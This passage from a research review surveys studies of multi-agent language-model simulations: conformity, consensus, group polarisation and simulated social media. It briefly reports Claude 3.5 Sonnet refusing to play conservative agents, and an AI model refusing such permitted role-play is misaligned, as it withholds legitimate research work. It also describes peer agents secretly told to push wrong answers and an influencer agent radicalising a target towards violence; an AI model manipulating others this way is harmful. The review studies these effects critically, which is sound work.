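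With 24 agents, interaction changed individual preferences in three ways. Groups running on Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o amplified an existing preference for "Mexican" over "American". They developed a preference for "African" over "White", although individual agents were neutral. They mostly settled on "gay", although individual agents initially favoured "straight". A simpler naming game, in which each agent has a fixed preference, produces only amplification. The other two effects depend on how language models respond to their histories, and the direction of the group's preference varies by model. Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his", although their individual preferences were nearly identical.

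As groups grew, a larger share of runs ended on the same word, until all of them did. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share ending on "African" rose with group size from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100%. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents (Llama with "short" and "tall") to about ten thousand (Qwen with "Black" and "White").

Larger groups are more likely to amplify the model's slight but consistent preference, because chance is less likely to put another answer ahead early on. As a rough illustration, suppose each agent independently picks M with a probability of 56%, as in Llama's third interaction. In a group of 24, M would still be behind about 21% of the time, and the early leader may then win. With 1,000 agents, M would be behind in fewer than one in 10,000 groups.

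As exceptions, large Llama groups never settled between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". The game also involves hardly any conversation. In a version where agents gave short reasons, however, groups of neutral agents still developed preferences, which still grew stronger with group size.

### Following the majority without a reward

Agents in the naming game earn points for matching, which gives them a reason to converge. Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia removed that incentive in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. Each agent started with one of two opinions. One agent at a time then received a list of everyone else's current opinions and chose again, with no memory, reward or instruction to agree. The opinions were random letters because, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*,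 words such as "yes" and "no" already have positive or negative associations.

Groups of 50 running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, and those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku in none. For nearly all models, the probability that an agent chose the first option followed the same curve, which also appears in the Ising model:

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\big[\tanh(\beta m)+1\big]$$

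Here $m$ is the average opinion in the group, from −1 to 1, and $\beta$ is the "majority force". If 30 agents favour the first option and 20 the second, then $m=0.2$. With $\beta=1$, an agent has a 60% chance of picking the first option, which equals that option's current share, so the majority does not tend to grow. With $\beta=3$, the chance is 77%, so the majority tends to grow.

A majority can grow without reaching complete agreement, because an agent still dissents with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$ even when all the others agree. A group of $N$ therefore has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at a time. This number falls below one when the majority force $\beta$ exceeds $(\ln N)/2$, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups need a stronger force, but in most models the force weakens as the list gets longer. Full agreement becomes very unlikely above about 30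 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

These limits rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. If the relationship still holds, current models should agree in much larger groups. The researchers also compare the limits with the size of an informal human group, roughly 200 people. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) rightly urges caution about this comparison, because people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents saw only a list of choices.

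*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and offers a more mundane explanation for the limits. Agents recognised a large majority in a list of any length, but as the list grew they became worse at identifying which side had a narrow lead. However, the original study found no major loss of accuracy on plain counting tasks when lists were longer, so poor counting alone doesn't explain the limits.

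Larger groups find it harder to agree in this experiment, but in the naming game they become more predictable. The likely reason is that each agent here reads a list that grows with every additional member, while an agent in the naming game sees its last five interactions regardless of group size.

### From arbitrary letters to political opinions

Agents lose nothing by agreeing on a letter, because any letter will do and a shared one is useful. The same is true of "gay" and "straight" in the naming game, where the words are only labels. But when agents agree on energy policy or abortion, the group loses positions that many people hold. Models also tend to have leanings on such questions, which can reinforce or counteract the majority's influence.

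De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured both forces in nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They added the model's leaning $h$ to the curve:

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\big[\tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big)+1\big]$$

Suppose $\beta=2$ and 95% of a large group starts on the side that the model disfavours, so $m=-0.9$. With a leaning of $h=0.2$, an agent picks the favoured side only 6% of the time, and about 94% of the group stays on the disfavoured side. With $h=0.3$, the probability is only 8% at first, but that is enough for the favoured side to keep growing until it takes over. From this starting point, the favoured side takes over when $h$ is above about 0.27.

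In the simulations, the starting split affected the final opinion on some questions but not others. Groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B chose between classifying people by the gender they identify with and by biological sex. From an even start, the groups always moved towards self-identification. When 70% of agents started out favouring biological sex, some groups moved towards self-identification and others towards biological sex. When 90% did, nearly all groups stayed with biological sex. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma's groups ended up favouring renewables from any starting split. With either Gemma or Gemini, groups could get stuck on the opinion their model leaned against for around 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for ChatGPT.

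Temporary pressure can also have a lasting effect on a group's opinion. On the gender question, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The phrase "small numbers of adversarial agents" in the abstract understates the share of stubborn agents on the gender question, which was 35 out of 85. In the title, "misalignment" means only that a group departs from the side it would choose from an even start, whether or not that side is the better one.

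Unlike these agents, each agent in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) was told its own previous answer, a yes or no to a question about green energy, vaccination or responsible AI. The prompt also gave the percentage of its ten peers who disagreed. The probability of switching again followed an S-shaped curve, but the tipping point depended on the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash typically switched only when more than 70% of peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini, tested only on green energy, switched at 40–50%.

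The tipping point also depended on the direction of the change. For questions about feelings towards green energy, Gemini's tipping point was 63% for a change from yes to no and 93% for the reverse. For questions about values, Gemini was harder to move from yes to no than from no to yes.

Such asymmetries can preserve a minority opinion. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 100 Gemini agents in various networks and gave 20% of them the answer "no" to a question on which "no" was hard to change. No run reached consensus when every agent was connected to every other, but every run reached consensus on a lattice, where agents had contact only with those nearby. An agent that had answered "no" switched only when about 95% of its peers disagreed, and in the fully connected network only 81% of each such agent's peers did. On a lattice, some of these agents happened to have almost no allies nearby. They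 switched first, which left the others with fewer allies. More contact therefore preserved disagreement, although nothing pushed the two sides apart.

### Measuring and delaying the loss of variety

The agents of Fadel and colleagues discussed politics in full sentences, which is closer to real use. To isolate the effect of discussion, the researchers subtracted the final variance of stances in a group from the final variance among the same agents run alone:

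$$C=\sigma^2_{\text{alone}}-\sigma^2_{\text{group}}$$

Both versions started from identical first-round texts, so a positive $C$ means that interaction caused an extra loss of variance. $C$ averaged 0.21 on a scale where variance cannot exceed 1. Agents working alone lost the 44% already mentioned, while groups lost about 70% when each agent had six neighbours in the network and 86% when every agent read all the others.

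In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still had a stance ended on the same side, and in 21 of those they all held the same extreme position. Groups moved further from neutral instead of compromising, with the average distance rising from 0.70 to 0.78, while among agents running alone it fell to 0.60. Averaging opinions cannot make a balanced group unanimously extreme, so the agents must be doing something else. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) likewise found that agents from some model families moved outside the range of the group's starting opinions.

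Fadel and colleagues tested three ways to slow the loss by changing what agents read and how they answer. The most effective, Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate, builds on the merging of near-duplicate arguments described earlier:

- It sorts the remaining arguments by side, and brings back recent arguments for a side that has almost disappeared.
- Each agent answers twice, once with each side's arguments first. Its stance changes only if both answers move it in the same direction, and then only by the smaller amount.
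- An agent that has not moved for two rounds must consider an argument for the opposite side and answer again.

The method delayed the point at which variance fell to half its starting value by about one round, from round 2.84 on average to round 3.95. Variance had still halved by round ten in 91 of 108 runs. The method did slightly more than delay convergence, however, since final variance was twice as high as without it (0.23 against 0.11) and no group ended in complete consensus.

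The gain could be partly an artefact, since the model that scored the stances also decided which changes to accept. The method may also preserve variety simply by making agents less responsive to good and bad arguments alike. All the agents ran on small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Groups suffered about two thirds of their total loss by round two, so Fadel and colleagues recommend a simpler precaution: collecting each agent's judgement before it reads anyone else's.

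### When the other agents are wrong

Researchers can use questions with a right answer to test whether agents copy others' mistakes. These tests are modelled on experiments from the 1950s in which Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), participants conformed about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. Dolan describes an AI version by De Marzo's group, in which models that answered perfectly alone began to choose the wrong line when told in the prompt that others had chosen it.

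In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent read five peers' answers to a factual, reasoning or tool-use question, along with their reasons, then made the final decision. The researchers secretly told some of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy fell sharply once there were three, a majority. When all five argued for a wrong answer, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Accuracy also fell when these peers wrote longer arguments or were more capable.

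Newer models also conform, within limits. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on sentences with a missing word. Each model answered the same question 100 times alone and 100 times after reading which word the other participants had supposedly chosen. When the others' word was one the model often used, that word's share of the model's answers rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 with ten. When the word gave the sentence a very different meaning, its share did not rise. Several words could fit each blank, so the study measured conformity but did not test whether models would adopt a wrong answer.

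*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a contrary result. In its Asch-style test, models almost never followed a wrong majority, and gpt-oss-120B began to do so only when the prompt named the experiment. Some apparent conformity may therefore come from models imitating a famous study. This objection applies less to the results of Ko and colleagues, whose task looks less like Asch's and whose agents had arguments to consider. Agents seem to follow others most readily when the answer is plausible to them or comes with reasons, and both conditions are common in ordinary discussion.

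### Why copies of one model are not independent voices

Developers often put the same question to several agents and take the majority answer. This works well if the agents make independent mistakes. When three agents are each right with probability $p$, the majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=3p^2-2p^3$$

With $p=0.6$, this gives 64.8%. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single agent. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a real case in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek produced stock-trading signals. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time, but it was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as one model alone.

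Copies of a single model share all their training, so their errors are probably at least as similar. Random sampling makes their answers vary but does not remove shared misconceptions. Suppose three quarters of questions are ordinary and the rest are misleading, and each copy is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% of the time on misleading ones. One copy is then right 75% of the time overall. A majority vote of three copies is right on 97.2% of ordinary questions and 21.6% of misleading ones, or 78.3% overall, compared with 84.4% for three independent agents that are each right 75% of the time. With many more copies, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary questions and 0% on misleading ones, so its overall accuracy falls back towards 75%.

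*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of $n$ is worth when the correlation between their votes is $\gamma$:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and at 0.5, 25 agents are equivalent to fewer than two.

Using different models is of limited help because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

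In these comparisons the models voted without reading one another's answers. Discussion can correct mistakes, as it did in the mathematics groups of the previous section, but it also makes the votes less independent. A contested political question has no right answer for discussion to lead towards. If 25 copies of one model agree on immigration after ten rounds of discussion, that is weak evidence that 25 different people would agree.

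## Discussions among agents that already agree

People who agree often become more extreme after talking to each other. A Progressive Policy Institute review of a book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes an experiment with discussion groups that were either all liberal or all conservative. Members of almost every group held more extreme positions afterwards.

Psychologists use the term group polarisation when discussion moves a group further in the direction it already favoured. The name is slightly confusing, because the group moves to one side and need not split. A society divides if groups on opposite sides both do this. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (1999) called the effect "a striking empirical regularity", though it has exceptions. Groups organised by James Fishkin, which received prepared materials on each issue, did not systematically polarise (Sunstein, 2000).

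### Why people become more extreme

One standard explanation of why like-minded groups become more extreme is that people hear new arguments for their own side. In Mäs and Flache's model, a person's opinion is the average value of the arguments they know. Suppose three people know the same argument against a proposal (−1), and each also knows two arguments for it (+1 each) that the others have not heard. Each has an opinion of $(2-1)/3=0.33$. Once they have shared everything, each knows six arguments for and one against, and the opinion rises to $(6-1)/7=0.71$.

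The other explanation is social comparison. People want the group's approval, so they compare their views with the others' and move a little further in the direction the group admires. When several people do this, the whole group shifts. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found good evidence for both explanations.

People who already agree may become more extreme when they talk because they hear new arguments or because they want approval. It is not clear that either explanation applies to AI agents. Copies of one language model have much the same arguments available, so discussion may give them few new ones. An agent also has no clear counterpart to the wish for approval, although it might imitate people who have it.

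### The classic experiment with four agents

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) directly tests group polarisation, adapting an experiment by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, who named the effect in the 1960s. Four agents running on the same model started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, so the group already favoured the positive side. They discussed a question until they agreed, then rated it again individually.

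Over 24 runs, the average rating fell by 0.09 points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.56, which gives a standard error of about 0.11, so the result is compatible with no shift but not with a large move towards +3. The agents mostly compromised, with a final average between 1 and 2 in 21 of the runs.

The researchers then tried to produce polarisation by adding a sentence to every agent's profile. Telling agents that they found unfamiliar arguments easier to agree with raised the average by 0.19 points, too little to rule out chance. This is a weak test of the first explanation, because the sentence made agents receptive to new arguments but did not give them any. Telling agents that they preferred speaking their mind to settling in the middle produced two and a half times as much discussion, but the ratings barely changed.

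### Agents that abandon a shared view

In other experiments, agents moved away from the view they shared. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld et al., 2024), agents playing Republicans moved towards the opinion of a "default" agent with no assigned party, even when only Republicans were debating. The default agent's opinion was closer to the Democrats' on most topics. This looks like model leaning. So does the result of *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), where pairs of agents often converged near the answer the model gave when it was assigned no opinion.

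Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026), in *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, tested many more models. The nine included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all now superseded. The researchers put two agents running on the same model in a chatroom and told both to agree strongly with the same liberal or conservative statement. The agents exchanged 20 messages about abortion, climate change, gender identity, gun control, healthcare, immigration, marijuana or racial attitudes. The researchers ran 50 conversations for each combination of topic, side and model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to play conservatives, so all its conversations were between liberals.

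A separate model, Llama 3 70B, placed each message on a five-point scale. The researchers counted a drift when an agent assigned to one side wrote a message supporting the other. Drifts were common, often began within a few messages, and mostly went from conservative to liberal. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 shifted most on marijuana, and GPT-4o on healthcare. When Mixtral agents discussed climate change from the conservative side, 92% of two-agent conversations drifted, as did 96% of those with five agents and 86% of those with ten. No conversation drifted the other way. Telling agents to be protective of their view made no difference.

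The first agent to change its view can't have been giving in to its partner, because the partner still held the view they had shared. Coppolillo and colleagues therefore attribute the first change to the model, though agreeableness may explain why the second agent sometimes followed.

Questioning the agents individually had revealed much less. The researchers gave each agent a statement supporting its own side ten times, and only Gemma 1.1 and GPT-3.5 showed a noticeable liberal leaning. But this comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers averaged the ten questionnaire answers while taking the largest deviation from each conversation. If each message had a 5% chance of supporting the wrong side, regardless of what the agent had read, the agent's average would hardly change, yet 64% of 20-message conversations would contain at least one such message.

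However, random slips would affect both sides equally, so they can't explain why Mixtral drifted in only one direction. When the researchers rescored Mixtral's two-agent conversations on climate change with Gemini 2.0 Flash, they found a liberal drift in 93% of the conservative conversations and a conservative drift in 30% of the liberal ones. The imbalance is therefore fairly secure, though the new scores cast doubt on the complete absence of conservative drift.

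The result is also harder to interpret because the program rewrote an agent's instructions whenever the scoring model detected a change of stance. One conciliatory sentence, or one scoring mistake, could weaken the agent's assigned opinion for the rest of the conversation. The experiment also didn't compare these agents with agents writing the same number of messages alone, which Fadel and colleagues showed can change opinions considerably. It is good evidence that an assigned opinion can give way over several messages, but it doesn't show how much of that change the other agent caused.

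It also could not have detected group polarisation, because the agents started at strong agreement, the end of the scale, and could only stay there or become more moderate. Coppolillo and colleagues treated no change as the correct outcome for an unbiased agent, but like-minded people with moderate opinions would often be expected to become more extreme.

### Like-minded agents that did become more extreme

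Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, assigned Llama 3.2 agents to political parties and scored their statements from 1 to 7. When two agents from the same party debated, with or without a neutral agent, they took stronger positions on some topics. When the debate included both parties, Republican agents tended to move towards the Democrats.

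Bandaru and colleagues' finding that agents' attitudes intensified contradicts Taubenfeld and colleagues, who found no intensification. Differences in method could explain the conflict. Taubenfeld's agents rated their own attitudes, while Bandaru's team used a separate model as judge. Bandaru's team also replaced broad topics with specific questions and prepared arguments for and against, which may have given agents more to tell each other. The language models also differed, and there were only ten debates per topic, so it is hard to know which difference was responsible.

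Ohagi (2024), in *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, gave agents like-minded company by biasing the selection of their discussion partners. A hundred agents started evenly spread over five positions, from −2 to 2, and each read the opinions of five others per round. The program was more likely to select partners who were on the agent's own side and more extreme. An agent at 1 was about 15 times as likely to meet a given agent at 2 as one at −2 under the stronger of two settings, and about three times as likely under the weaker one.

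After ten rounds of discussion on whether AI should have human rights, GPT-4 agents writing in English split 55 to 45 between the two extremes under the stronger setting. Under the weaker one, 99 of the 100 were firmly against. The results also depended on the topic and language. On whether master's graduates should get a job or start a doctorate, GPT-4 agents split under both settings in English, but all ended up neutral in Japanese.

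Ohagi also fitted a line to the changes in stance on AI rights. For GPT-4 in English, the weights were

$$x_i(t+1)\approx 0.72\,x_i(t)+0.53\,\bar{x}_{\text{partners}}(t)$$

In the averaging models, such weights add up to one. Here they add up to 1.25, which would make a group whose members all stand at 1 more extreme, even if none of them had met a more extreme agent. For GPT-3.5 in Japanese they add up to 0.98, and those agents converged on one position in every run. A straight line only roughly describes choices between five fixed positions, but these weights suggest that some language models intensify a shared opinion.

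### A partner instructed to intensify a view

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate pressure instead of open discussion. A target agent played one of 3,309 personas, each based on a respondent to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. An influencer agent talked to the target until it had identified a belief that mattered to the target, such as that spending time outdoors is beneficial. The target also chose the belief that mattered least to it from a list of trivial ones, such as that violets are more appealing than roses. Both agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B.

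The two agents then had a 30-turn conversation in which the influencer tried to make the target more extreme about one of these beliefs. In control conversations, the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the researchers asked the target six questions, which they kept out of the conversation:

- how important the belief was, on a five-point scale
- how warmly it felt towards supporters and opponents, each from 0 to 100, with the difference as the score
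- how much money it would give each month to support the belief
- how many hours a week it would devote to the belief
- whether it would join a protest that might turn violent
- whether it would go to war for the belief

The influencer raised all six measures compared with the neutral partner, even for the trivial belief. The effect on violent protest was small and appeared only after about ten turns. To compare the two kinds of belief, the researchers calculated

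$$\Delta=(R_{\text{influencer}}-R_{\text{control}})-(P_{\text{influencer}}-P_{\text{control}})$$

where $R$ is the score for the important belief and $P$ the score for the trivial one. For example, if the influencer raised the difference in warmth from 50 to 80 for the important belief and from 15 to 30 for the trivial one, $\Delta$ would be $30-15=15$. The actual $\Delta$ was positive on all six measures and grew during the conversation. Seckin and colleagues plot these effects over time without giving a summary figure for their size.

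$\Delta$ was already positive at the start. The researchers attribute this to the target's existing preference for the important belief, but the subtraction should have removed that preference, since the control conversations concerned the same belief. An immediate response to the influencer, or some difference between the groups, seems a more likely explanation.

Reinforcing an important belief also affected the target's answers about a related one, while its answers about the trivial belief stayed low. Seckin and colleagues take this as evidence that the target was not just giving higher numbers to please its partner. However, some related beliefs were close to paraphrases of the important ones. In one pair, the first belief was that people present an idealised version of themselves online, and the second was that many people hide their struggles online. An agent that merely went along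 with the first would probably go along with the second.

The researchers also compared eight versions of the influencer's instructions, including emotional appeals, flattery and criticism of opponents. All of them worked better than the neutral control, and none was best on every measure. Most measures rose quickly and then levelled off or fell.

The same general pattern appeared with Qwen3-8B. However, both models are small, and the answers about war changed with the wording of the question. The influencer's instructions also set its feelings, spending and time commitment to extreme values, while the neutral partner's instructions set them to the midpoint or zero. Some of the effect could therefore be imitation. The target was answering hypothetical questions in character, so its stated willingness to fight for the benefits of fresh air is weak evidence of what an agent with real money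 or tools would do.

### Open discussion and constant pressure

The drift found by Coppolillo and colleagues and the radicalisation found by Seckin and colleagues could come from the same kind of agent. Suppose that in each round an agent moves a share $a$ of the way towards its partner and a share $b$ towards the model's own leaning $m$:

$$x_i(t+1)=x_i(t)+a\,[x_j(t)-x_i(t)]+b\,[m-x_i(t)]$$

Let $a=0.3$, $b=0.1$ and $m=0.2$, and let two agents start at −0.5. Because they agree, neither influences the other, and only the leaning moves them. After ten rounds both are at about −0.04, and they eventually settle at 0.2. If one agent instead has a partner fixed at −1, it settles at −0.7, more extreme than where it began. The values are invented, but they show that a small leaning can determine where two agents end up when both are free to change, and still be outweighed by the influence of a partner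 that never moves.

The experiments also differed in where the beliefs came from. Coppolillo and colleagues assigned political opinions, some of which the model would not have expressed unprompted. In the other experiment, the important belief arose in the target's own conversation, so the model probably leaned towards it, or at least not against it. The choice of model is unlikely to explain the whole difference in results, since versions of Llama 3.1 drifted in one experiment and became more extreme in the other.

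Seckin and colleagues tested an influencer that always tried to intensify the target's belief and a control partner that was neutral, but not a partner that simply shared the belief. A closer test of group polarisation would pair agents that hold the same moderate opinion for different reasons, and instruct neither to persuade the other.

### Whether agents seek out similar agents

Such discussions matter more if agents end up among like-minded agents without a researcher arranging it. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, He, Wallis and colleagues (2024) looked for this on Chirper, a social platform where people could create AI characters but not post themselves. They analysed 312,969 follows, likes, dislikes and mentions among 33,299 chatbots during the platform's first 28 days. Most of the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, and the researchers had not told them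 to prefer similar characters.

Three communities had formed by day 14, and they largely matched the chatbots' languages. The 17,746 chatbots that mainly used English had formed five communities by day 28, and members' posts were slightly closer to their own community's average than to the average of all English-language chatbots. Pairs of chatbots that interacted more often also wrote more similar posts, but this effect was weak. The correlation between how often two chatbots interacted and how much their posts differed was between −0.013 and −0.024, which accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation.

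He and colleagues interpret this as homophily. The platform may have contributed, because a chatbot's feed included results from its own searches and posts from accounts it followed. A character that searches in Japanese will mostly find posts in Japanese, regardless of which accounts it prefers. The lead researcher also co-founded a business that simulates consumers with groups of chatbots, and so has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots resemble people.

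The study measured what chatbots posted about, not whether their opinions changed. If interaction had steadily made community members more alike, their posts should have moved closer to the community average each week, relative to the overall average. The difference was 0.31 standard deviations after one week, then 0.25, 0.18 and 0.33. This is a loose test because new chatbots kept joining and the communities changed, but it gives no sign of steady convergence.

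## Simulated social media platforms and attempts to reduce polarisation

Some researchers have built simulated social media platforms where agents read a feed, repost and follow one another. The researchers can then test changes that companies are unlikely to try on all their users at once.

### How reposts build a network

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) put 500 GPT-4o-mini agents on a very simple platform. They based the agents' personas on the American National Election Studies, a survey of voters, so that age, income, religion and party loyalty varied as they do among real Americans. A language model then expanded each persona into a user biography by adding an occupation and hobbies.

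The program picked an agent at random in each of 10,000 steps. The agent could write a post about one of ten news headlines or repost something from its timeline, and could also follow another user. The timeline held ten posts, five from accounts the agent followed and five from strangers whose posts had attracted many reposts.

Suppose agent A follows B, and B reposts an angry message by C about the other party. A can now see the message despite having had no connection to C. If A then follows C, C's later posts can appear in A's timeline, and A can repost them to its own followers. Reposts therefore determine which accounts an agent comes across and can follow. Larooij and Törnberg argue that agents repost what provokes a partisan reaction, so these reactions also shape the follower network.

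They measured three outcomes, each averaged over five runs. For like-minded clustering they used the E–I index, where $E$ is the number of ties between political groups and $I$ the number within them:

$$\text{E–I}=\frac{E-I}{E+I}$$

The index was −0.84, which means that about 92% of ties stayed within a group. The Gini coefficient measured concentration of attention. It is 0 when everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 when one account has nearly all of them. It was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts, and the top tenth of agents had 75–80% of all followers. The measure of how much extreme voices were amplified was the correlation between how partisan an agent was and how much attention it got, which was only 0.11 for followers and 0.09 for reposts. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower counts, and in one of the five runs the correlation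 was 0.01.

The agents' politics came from their personas, and the researchers measured only who followed and reposted whom, not whether opinions changed.

Half of each timeline consisted of popular posts by strangers, and selecting posts this way is a simple recommendation algorithm. Larooij and Törnberg therefore overstate their result when they write that these problems arose "in the absence of recommendation algorithms". One of their six interventions removed this algorithm, and its results are a better test of the claim.

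### What six interventions changed

| Intervention | Like-minded clustering | Concentration of attention | Amplification of extreme voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in chronological order | No reduction | Much lower (Gini 0.51 for followers, 0.73 for reposts) | Higher |
| Favour posts with few reposts | No measurable change | Somewhat lower | No measurable change |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
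| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Slightly lower (E–I index −0.74) | Slightly higher | Much lower |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide biographies | Little change | Slightly higher | Little change |

With the chronological feed, the most popular agent had 56 followers on average instead of 203, because popular posts no longer got extra visibility. But the link between extremity and attention grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more when no algorithm filters the rest. Another explanation is statistical. In the original version, a few agents became hugely popular, probably often through early luck, which would hide any small advantage that extreme agents had. If the spread of follower counts halves while extreme agents keep the same advantage, the correlation doubles. The result therefore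 doesn't show that agents saw more extreme content or liked it more.

Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the advantage of extreme agents. It also raised the share of ties between political groups from about 8% to 13%. But attention became slightly more concentrated, because a small set of posts scored highly.

Hiding biographies barely affected clustering, so agents could apparently recognise their own side from posts alone. Michailidis and colleagues similarly found that the partisan lines in an agent's own instructions mattered much more than those in the profiles it could see.

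The researchers made the interventions stronger than would be plausible on a real platform, so they treat the effects as upper bounds. However, the four changes to the feed affected only the five posts from strangers. None of the six interventions removed reposting or its connection to following, so the study did not directly test the mechanism the researchers blame.

These results are hard to check against the feed experiments with people. Guess and colleagues gave the chronological feed to only a small share of users, too few to change who became popular on Facebook as a whole.

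### Fixed ties and changing opinions

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Echo Chambers*, did nearly the opposite, keeping the ties fixed and letting opinions change. They placed 50 agents, also running on GPT-4o-mini, in one of three networks:

- a small-world network, with tight clusters and short paths between them
- a scale-free network, where a few agents have far more ties than the rest
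- a random network

Over 30 simulated days, each agent read opinions from its neighbours, summarised them in a short-term and a long-term memory, and stated its own opinion on a scale from −2 to 2.

A recommendation rule showed agents only neighbours whose opinions were within two points of their own, which is half the scale. This blocked contact between strong opponents but still exposed agents to plenty of disagreement. For example, an agent at −1 could read a neighbour at 1.

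In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this simulation and ran each version five times. The table shows how three measures changed from start to finish, with the original result before the reproduction. The polarisation index can reach 4 on this scale, and neighbour disagreement is based on the squared differences between neighbours' opinions.

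| Network | Polarisation | Neighbour correlation (NCI) | Neighbour disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | +0.584 / +0.520 | +0.400 / +0.296 | −0.185 / +0.023 |
| Scale-free | +0.584 / +0.590 | +0.670 / +0.579 | −0.471 / −0.362 |
| Random | +0.936 / +0.460 | +0.486 / +0.353 | +0.164 / +0.048 |

The reproduction showed the same main pattern, with opinions spreading apart and neighbours becoming more alike. The evidence about network shape is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that neighbour disagreement rose only in the random network, and concluded that small-world and scale-free networks encourage echo chambers while random ones resist them. In the reproduction, neighbour disagreement also rose slightly in the small-world network. The random network had the largest increase in polarisation in the original study and the smallest in the reproduction, so the difference in polarisation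 between networks was probably due to chance.

Sarangi and colleagues then changed which neighbours agents read in the scale-free network. Polarisation started at about 2.13 in each case:

| Opinions shown | Final polarisation | Final NCI |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 2.722 | 0.382 |
| Random | 2.431 | 0.447 |
| Opposing | 1.796 | 0.412 |

Exposure to opposing views reduced polarisation to below its starting level. Random exposure still increased polarisation, by about half as much as exposure to similar views did, so the recommendation rule explains only part of the increase. The NCI did not fall with either opposing or random exposure. As under plain averaging, the smaller differences in opinion that remain can still match the pattern of connections in the network.

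Favouring posts from the other party achieved little on Larooij and Törnberg's platform. The two results are compatible because their study measured whom agents followed, while the other measured what agents said they believed. An agent might moderate its opinion after reading opponents' posts and still prefer to follow its own side.

People's opinions seem much harder to change than those of simulated agents. In the Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues and the Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues, seeing more opposing content did not make people more moderate. The simulated treatment was stronger, since every agent received opposing views at the same time, but a platform that relied on this simulation would probably overestimate the effect of showing people opposing views.

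Wang and colleagues also tried two gentler interventions on agents with extreme opinions. One showed them an opposing opinion, and the other general remarks such as "Issues are rarely black and white". Both reduced polarisation and the NCI. The second result is hard to apply to people, because a language model may treat such a remark as an instruction to be moderate, while a person can ignore it.

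Lower polarisation is not always an improvement. Jiang and colleagues calculated a penalty for each network that rises when agents disagree with their neighbours and when they move away from their own original opinions. They divided it by the lowest penalty possible in the same network. This ratio was about five times as high for the less polarised language-model agents as for the formula-driven ones, and half of the gap came from agents abandoning their original opinions.

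### Mixing personalities

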